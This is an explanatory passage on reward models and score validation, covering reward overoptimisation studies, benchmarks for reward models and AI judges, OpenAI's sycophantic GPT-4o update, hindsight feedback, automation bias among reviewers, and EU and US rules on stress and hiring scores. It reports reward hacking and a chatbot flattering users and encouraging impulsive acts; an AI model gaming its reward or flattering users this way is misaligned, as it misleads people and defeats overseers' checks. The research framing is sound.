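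Developers who train a chatbot on a reward score commonly add a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the two chatbots' probabilities of giving various answers differ. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. If a chatbot learns to give an answer that scores 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers, its average score rises by about 10 while nearly all its answers stay the same. The divergence stays small because the original chatbot already gave such answers occasionally.

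Kwa and colleagues also tested one small and one medium-sized reward model and found no clear evidence of heavy tails. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normal, and an automated search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. But they could examine only the scores, not the errors, and they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They point out that a reward with a fixed maximum prevents the worst case, but in the example above, a maximum of 5 points would still leave the answers with the odd phrase at the top.

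### The first overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to rate the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers (*best-of-n*) or by reinforcement learning.

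The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. This pattern is known as *overoptimisation*. Two formulas fitted the gold scores, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a lower gold score of about 1.16.

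Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons remained more reliable under optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on the training settings.

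The eventual fall in answer quality is thought to come mostly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The gold standard in these experiments was itself a reward model, so the curves show how optimisation separates a small reward model's scores from a large one's. They don't measure how far either departs from what people need. If the gold model gave high scores to confident answers with false dosages, a proxy that did the same would count as accurate. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the labels and what people want as their main limitation. It could make real overoptimisation start earlier than the curves suggest. They also warn against extrapolating from their models, which could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, to models that can.

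### How far more data helps

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, quality can start to fall before training has gone through the data once.

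Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is far below log M, the developer misses some of the possible gain. If K is far above log M, the extra optimisation gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

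In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. These results hardly distinguish the predicted curve from the logarithm, but the results for the larger proxies supported the predicted curve more clearly. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model as the gold standard, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

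### Do benchmarks predict the result of training?

Training a chatbot with every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks. The comparison helps only if reward models that score higher on the benchmark also produce better chatbots.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores are usually better at best-of-n, which means picking the best of n answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, on most of which the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on other tasks, and the models' results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. Most of these tasks, such as mathematics and programming, have answers that a program can check, so the correlation might be lower for helpfulness.

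Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. When Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with 17 different reward models, the worst reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 50 to 68 per cent on the benchmark gave similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot were built from different models, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the training method of a top-scoring one, instead of using the finished model.

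*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. Best-of-n depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is the best possible choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a chatbot tends to give one of three answers to a question. Scores of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 rank them exactly as scores of 2, 5 and 8 do, but training on the closer scores hardly moves the chatbot towards the best answer. Razin and colleagues prove that training becomes very slow when the scores of a chatbot's likely answers have low variance. The same reward model can give well-separated scores to one chatbot's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for every chatbot.

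Razin and colleagues took one reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked answers identically but gave them scores that were closer together, and so had lower variance. Although the copy ranked every pair of answers correctly, training with it improved the chatbot more slowly than training with models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the chatbot's answer pairs correctly. Accuracy mattered more over longer training, because quality under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could fall. After one pass through the data, the improvement in ground-truth scores correlated at 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the ground truth was itself a reward model.

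Wang and colleagues found that AI judges can make the right choices for bad reasons. This can matter a great deal in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges on three benchmarks and also checked whether each correct choice came with a sound reason.

| Benchmark | Correct choices, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
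|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct choices with unsound reasons. The judges make correct choices about equally often, but a chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the same chatbot trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Its reward rose steadily in both cases, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no warning. Lai and colleagues give the example of a judge that correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. Training with such a judge would teach a chatbot to use bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

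Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, the share of correct choices correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chatbot's results after training, while the share of cases where both the choice and the reason were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This is a promising test, but there were few judges, and one extreme failure can strongly affect a correlation in a small group. The judge that worked also belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the chatbot, which may explain part of its success. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote most of the reference reasons and checked the judges against them, so the results depend heavily on one model's output. Still, when the team trained judges to give sound reasons as well as correct choices, the resulting chatbots scored about 2 points higher on average than those trained with judges rewarded only for correct choices.

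Claims that a benchmark predicts training results need as much scrutiny as the reward models themselves. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a chatbot. Its rankings correlated at 0.26 with results for best-of-n and 0.37 with results for reinforcement learning. These correlations were higher than those of two earlier benchmarks, but with only six reward models, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance.

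### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly and changed its standing instructions. The next day, the company began to restore the previous version.

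OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

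Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that specifically tracked sycophancy. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

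The user trial was a weak check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to get a thumbs-up should do well on these measures whether or not it is more helpful. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more independent of the training, so they deserved more weight than their vagueness suggested.

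OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. A few days before the longer account, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

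### Approval and later outcomes

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel with a friend may enjoy hearing that they were. Whether the advice helped depends partly on what happens to the friendship. Researchers could test whether people's ratings reflect that outcome by randomly giving them either agreeable or candid advice, asking them to rate it straight away, and asking both friends a month later how the friendship was going. If agreeable advice got higher ratings but more of those friendships ended than with candid advice, the ratings would be a poor guide to the outcome.

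METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar comparison for programming in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools. The confidence interval was 2 to 39 per cent longer, according to a METR passage quoted in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*.

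That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In an update, METR (2026) estimates that late-2025 tools cut working time by 18 per cent for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more). For newly recruited developers, the estimated cut is 4 per cent (interval from 15 per cent less time to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the tools were probably speeding developers up by then, perhaps by much more than these figures suggest, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that may have benefited most. Developers would probably have reported feeling faster in both periods, so asking them would not have revealed the change.

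People who know about this gap may answer more cautiously. In a May 2026 survey about the value of using AI, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it studied. METR suggests its staff may have had the earlier findings in mind, and suspects that the highest estimates from others are too high. The staff's answers could also be too low, since knowing about a past error can lead people to overcorrect.

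### Feedback after the fact

*Hindsight feedback*, which people give after seeing how things turned out, can bring ratings closer to outcomes. Suppose a chatbot confidently tells a customer that a cheap laptop will run a video editor, and the customer gives the answer five stars. A week later, the editor keeps crashing, and the customer would now give the answer one star. A reward model trained on the first rating learns to reward confidence, while one trained on the second has a better chance of learning to reward correct advice about laptops.

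Hindsight can reduce the variance of the errors in the earlier formula. Suppose this variance equals the variance of quality, so that answers scoring 2 points higher are 1 point better on average. If hindsight cut the error variance to a third of that, answers scoring 2 points higher would be 1.5 points better on average.

Ratings made in hindsight can also be wrong, though. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and a patient who took a wrong dose without ill effects may never learn that it was wrong. Customers who have given up on the company may not answer its survey, even though the company most needs their opinions. Waiting for the consequences also slows down training. A developer could have another AI model predict the consequences and show them to raters straight away, but the ratings would then depend on how accurate the predictions were.

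Training can also exploit errors in a recorded outcome that replaces ratings. If the shop rewards its chatbot whenever a customer keeps a laptop, the chatbot can earn rewards by giving good advice, but also by recommending laptops that are hard to return or telling customers that crashes are normal. If the shop instead counts customers as satisfied when they don't contact it again within a month, it will reward advice that makes people give up. An AI programmer rewarded for finishing quickly may leave faults that nobody discovers for a year.

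Some outcomes also have heavier tails than ratings. A rating can't exceed five stars, but one large order or a recording error can make a sale look thousands of times more valuable than usual. Training on revenue could then reinforce whatever the chatbot happened to say before that sale.

The shop can look for such problems by keeping one outcome, such as repair requests, out of training. If both returns and repair requests fall, customers are probably getting better laptops, but if repair requests rise as returns fall, the chatbot has probably learned to discourage returns.

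## Deciding on use and supervising the score

An organisation's tests of a score will usually give mixed results. The score may be consistent when repeated, agree only weakly with people's own reports, and predict one outcome but not another. The organisation can use the score as claimed, narrow the claim, report only group averages, require separate evidence before acting on anyone's score, or withdraw the score.

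The choice depends on which claim failed and on what mistakes cost. If the hospital's watches misread the pulse on a busy ward, it should withdraw the score. If they detect arousal but not felt strain, it should narrow the claim to arousal. If high scorers are strained somewhat more often than other nurses, a high score may be a good reason to ask a nurse how they are, but a bad reason to cancel the nurse's shift. Acting on every high score is worthwhile only if:

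share of high scorers who need the action > cost of a wrong action / (cost of a wrong action + benefit of a right one)

In the earlier example, five of 100 high-scoring nurses were unfit to work. Sending all 100 home would make sense only if the benefit of keeping one unfit nurse off the ward was more than 19 times the harm of sending one fit nurse home. Much weaker evidence can justify a short conversation, because it is a very small burden.

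Group averages reduce random error. If each nurse's score is typically off by 20 points, and the errors are unrelated, the average for 25 nurses is typically off by 4. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects the whole group, such as one caused by a hot ward or a run of night shifts. It is therefore safer to compare a ward's averages from different periods with similar rotas than to rank wards against each other. The groups also have to be large, because an average of three nurses reveals a lot about each of them.

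### A file for a workplace stress score

The hospital can record its decision in a file that lists the claims in order, from the pulse to the shift. Before collecting any data, it should write down what result would lead it to reject each claim. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for 500 watches will be tempted to call a correlation of 0.1 encouraging. The thresholds below are invented, and a hospital should set its own according to how much harm mistakes would do. The last column gives the use the evidence would still support if the claim in that row failed but the claims above it held.

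| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat it | Use still permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watch records the pulse correctly on the ward | Nurses also wear a medical heart monitor for ten full shifts | More than 5% of readings are clearly wrong, or most of the shift has no score | None |
| The score rises with psychological arousal | The same nurses do a stressful task and a calm one, both standing, and on another day drink coffee | Coffee raises the score as much as the stressful task does | Nurses can see their own heart rate, without the word "stress" |
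| A nurse's score rises when that nurse feels more strained | Nurses report their strain four times a shift for a month without seeing their scores | The average correlation within nurses is below 0.3, or more than 10% of nurses show the opposite relation | Nurses can see a number labelled "arousal" |
| A higher ward average means a more strained ward | The hospital compares averages with anonymous monthly surveys for a year | The averages follow the number of night shifts and not the surveys | Nurses can see their own stress scores |
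| A high monthly score identifies a nurse under lasting strain | Occupational health staff interview high and low scorers without knowing the scores | Fewer than half the high scorers are under lasting strain | The hospital can also track ward averages |
| Cancelling high scorers' shifts reduces errors | Some wards, chosen at random, use the scores, while on others managers only ask nurses how they are coping | Wards with the scores make no fewer errors | A high score can prompt a conversation but not a change of shift |

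Published studies support only the claims near the top of this table. The laboratory test of the Garmin watch supports the claim about arousal, at least for people doing mental tasks. The next claim would have failed in Siepe and colleagues' study, where the watch's score hardly tracked the stress that students reported. Nurses may differ from students, so the hospital could run its own study. Until it has better results, it should label the score "arousal" and show it only to the wearer.

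### What a human reviewer can correct

Organisations often promise that a person will check each score before anyone acts on it. This helps little if the reviewer sees only the score and the data behind it. Suppose the watches flag 100 nurses, 20 of whom are strained. The manager can't tell from the heart traces whether a nurse is worried or has had coffee. If the manager overturns 30 flags, about six of those will have been correct. About 14 of the 70 nurses still flagged will be strained, which is still 20 per cent.

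The manager does much better by asking the nurses. If their answers confirm 15 of the 20 strained nurses and clear 70 of the other 80, 25 flags remain, and 15 of them (60 per cent) are correct. The improvement comes from the new information, so the manager needs no special skill at reading traces.

A reviewer who sees the same input as the AI can sometimes correct its score by knowing more about the subject. For example, a pharmacist who reads the same answer as an AI judge may spot a false dosage that the judge missed. But reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. A radiologist may later see the result of a biopsy, whereas a manager who overrules a stress score may never learn whether the decision was right.

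Even experts follow bad advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the correct grade only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

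Reviewers can also rely on a score too little, like the caseworkers who largely ignored a tool's suggestions for jobseekers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a reviewer can therefore make a good score less accurate, so an overseer should test the reviewer and the score together.

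If a reviewer has already seen a score, their agreement with it is poor evidence that the score is right. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with the score in 60 per cent of cases, but seeing it first leads them to accept it in half of the remaining cases. Agreement rises to 80 per cent although the score is no better. If the developer then uses the reviewer's verdicts as training labels, the next version will learn some of the first version's mistakes.

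The solution is to have reviewers record their own rating before they see the score. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Rating first therefore keeps the reviewers' initial ratings independent of the score but doesn't guarantee better final decisions.

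An organisation can keep both the reviewer's first rating and the final decision. It can compare the first rating with the score to test the score, and compare the final decision with any trusted outcomes it has to test the review process. It can also include cases with deliberately wrong scores in reviewers' training to find out how often reviewers notice the errors, but it shouldn't do this with decisions about real people.

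### Supervising the score over time

Evidence collected before approval can go out of date. A provider may replace the model, nurses may learn to lower their scores, or the hospital may hire people unlike those in its study.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained raters score a random sample each month without seeing the AI's scores | Falling agreement between the score and people | Errors that the raters share with the AI |
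| The system rescores a fixed set of items after each update and on a schedule | A change in the instrument, including one the provider didn't announce | A change in the people or texts it now scores |
| The overseer compares errors across groups, such as night staff or people on heart medication | Errors that fall mostly on one group | Problems in groups too small to measure, or bias in the labels themselves |
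| Staff record every appeal, its reason and its result | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Errors that people don't notice or don't dare report |
| The overseer repeats the main validation studies after a relevant change | Whether the old evidence still applies | Gradual changes between studies |

Blind ratings and fixed items are most useful together. If an AI judge gives the fixed items the same scores as last year but agrees less with people on new answers, either the answers or the raters have probably changed. If its scores on the fixed items have moved, the judge has changed. For a watch, the fixed items would be stored sensor recordings that the supplier runs through each new version of its software. A hospital can't run this test alone, so it should ask for it in the contract.

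The monthly sample must include cases that the score did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among them. The sample must also be large enough to include rare errors. If a serious error affects 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, while a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. A random sample of 100 will include only about five cases from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the staff, so the hospital needs to sample more heavily from small groups.

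Appeals can suggest what causes errors, but they can't show how common errors are. If 40 nurses appeal and 30 turn out to be right, the hospital can't conclude that three quarters of all scores are wrong. But if 12 of those 30 use an asthma inhaler, it can test directly whether inhaler use affects the score. Appeals work only if people know that they have a score, what the hospital did because of it, and that appealing won't count against them.

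The amount of revalidation should match the change. After a small change to a judge's prompt, rescoring the fixed items and repeating the consistency checks may be enough. If a chatbot moves from tax to medical questions, the developer needs to compare the judge's scores with trusted ratings of medical answers. If the hospital starts using a wellness score to plan shifts, it needs a new study of the consequences. The hospital should also decide in advance who can suspend the score and what result would require it.

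### Documenting an AI judge

All this depends on knowing what the organisation tested. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI judges, with 45 questions on five cards. They cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the results. The cards follow the Adcock and Collier scheme that Wallach and colleagues adapted, so developers have to define the concept before they choose a judge.

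Some of the questions could reveal problems that a technical description leaves out. Developers have to consider whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all, what their criteria miss and whose values the criteria reflect. At the trial stage, they have to use a test set with both random and difficult cases, and list every model and prompt they tried. Without that list, a developer could try 50 prompts and report only the one that happened to agree best with people. The card for the final set-up records the model's version, the date of access, the settings and the full prompt, which an overseer needs to notice if one of them has changed.

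Chehbouni and colleagues object to the common assumption that a judge validated in one study will work in other settings. When a judge will stay in use, they ask how often the developer will re-evaluate it and what the plans are for maintaining or retiring it. They also ask how the harms of using the judge compare with those of the alternatives.

The cards have two weaknesses as a basis for approval. None of the 45 questions directly covers which result would defeat the developer's claim, so a developer could answer them all and still explain away every bad finding. An overseer can fix this by adding the column from the hospital's file. Chehbouni and colleagues also accept that moderate agreement may sometimes be good enough if it matches the state of the art. That is a weak standard for decisions about people, because the best available judge may still make too many mistakes. The proposal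 includes no experiment showing that developers who fill in the cards build better judges, though the cards would still help outsiders find gaps.

### Stress scores under EU law

In the European Union, the hospital's plan to send stressed nurses home would probably be illegal. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, heartbeats and typing patterns. It also protects job applicants.

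The Act's examples of emotions, such as anger and shame, don't include stress. But in guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission rules out general monitoring of stress at work and systems that detect burnout or depression there. An employer may measure anxiety only if high stress would pose a specific danger, for example to someone operating dangerous machinery, and may not then use the data to judge performance. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a different view.

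The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so the hospital could argue that it applies because strained nurses endanger patients. But the European Commission limits the exception to what is strictly necessary and expects employers to consider less intrusive methods. Asking nurses how they are coping is less intrusive, and the hospital would struggle to show that the watch works better.

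The Act classes fatigue, like pain, as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a system that warns a tired pilot or driver falls outside the ban. A supplier might be tempted to rename its stress score "fatigue", but it would then need evidence that the score detects fatigue. Calling the score "arousal" may not avoid the ban, because the European Commission says the ban would cover exam software that detects students' "emotional arousal".

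Two of the more cautious uses in the hospital's file could also be unlawful. The European Commission lists inferring emotions from video calls to monitor a team's mood as a prohibited use, so reporting only averages may not make a score legal. It allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach human resources or affect the person's job. This exception may not cover wellness watches, because the Commission also lists assessing employees' well-being as a prohibited use.

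A stress score based only on the words in employees' messages is outside this ban, because words alone are not biometric data. The ban depends on the kind of data, not on how good the evidence is. Such a score may still fall into the Act's *high-risk* category, which allows systems but imposes duties on their use. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary of the Commission's draft guidance, this category includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

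Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the results. A system that detects drowsy drivers is not high-risk on this ground.

### Human oversight and its dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

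These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and emotion recognition, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The ban on inferring emotions at work has not been postponed.

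Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Providers therefore have little official detail on how to meet the other requirements.

A company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke makes the same point about clinicians who review a system's output. Meeting the oversight duties also won't make the reviews accurate, because a trained manager with authority to override a nurse's stress score still needs other information about the nurse to judge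 whether the score is right.

### Validating employment tests in the United States

American law has long required some employers to validate their selection tests, but the federal government is now withdrawing from that approach. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits *disparate impact*, which arises when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer can't justify it. Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have set out how to justify a test. According to Mondaq, an employer whose test disproportionately harms a protected group must show through a formal validation study that the test is related to the job.

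The guidelines accept evidence that a test predicts job performance, samples the work or measures a characteristic the job requires. A company that rejected more Black applicants because of a personality score from photographs would need evidence of this kind. Showing that the score predicts pay would probably not be enough, because employers may pay more to people whose faces they like.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In its view, selection procedures are presumptively job-related. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. The National Law Review reported that final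 action was scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, so employers should check whether the agency has kept to that schedule.

Former leaders of the agency dispute the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the ban on disparate impact as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination. They also criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

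The opinion doesn't repeal Title VII or bind the courts. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it after the guidelines are gone. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) also warn employers against abandoning validation studies. An employer who is sued over a hiring score will still need evidence that the score relates to the job, and that evidence is much harder to collect after the applicants have been rejected.
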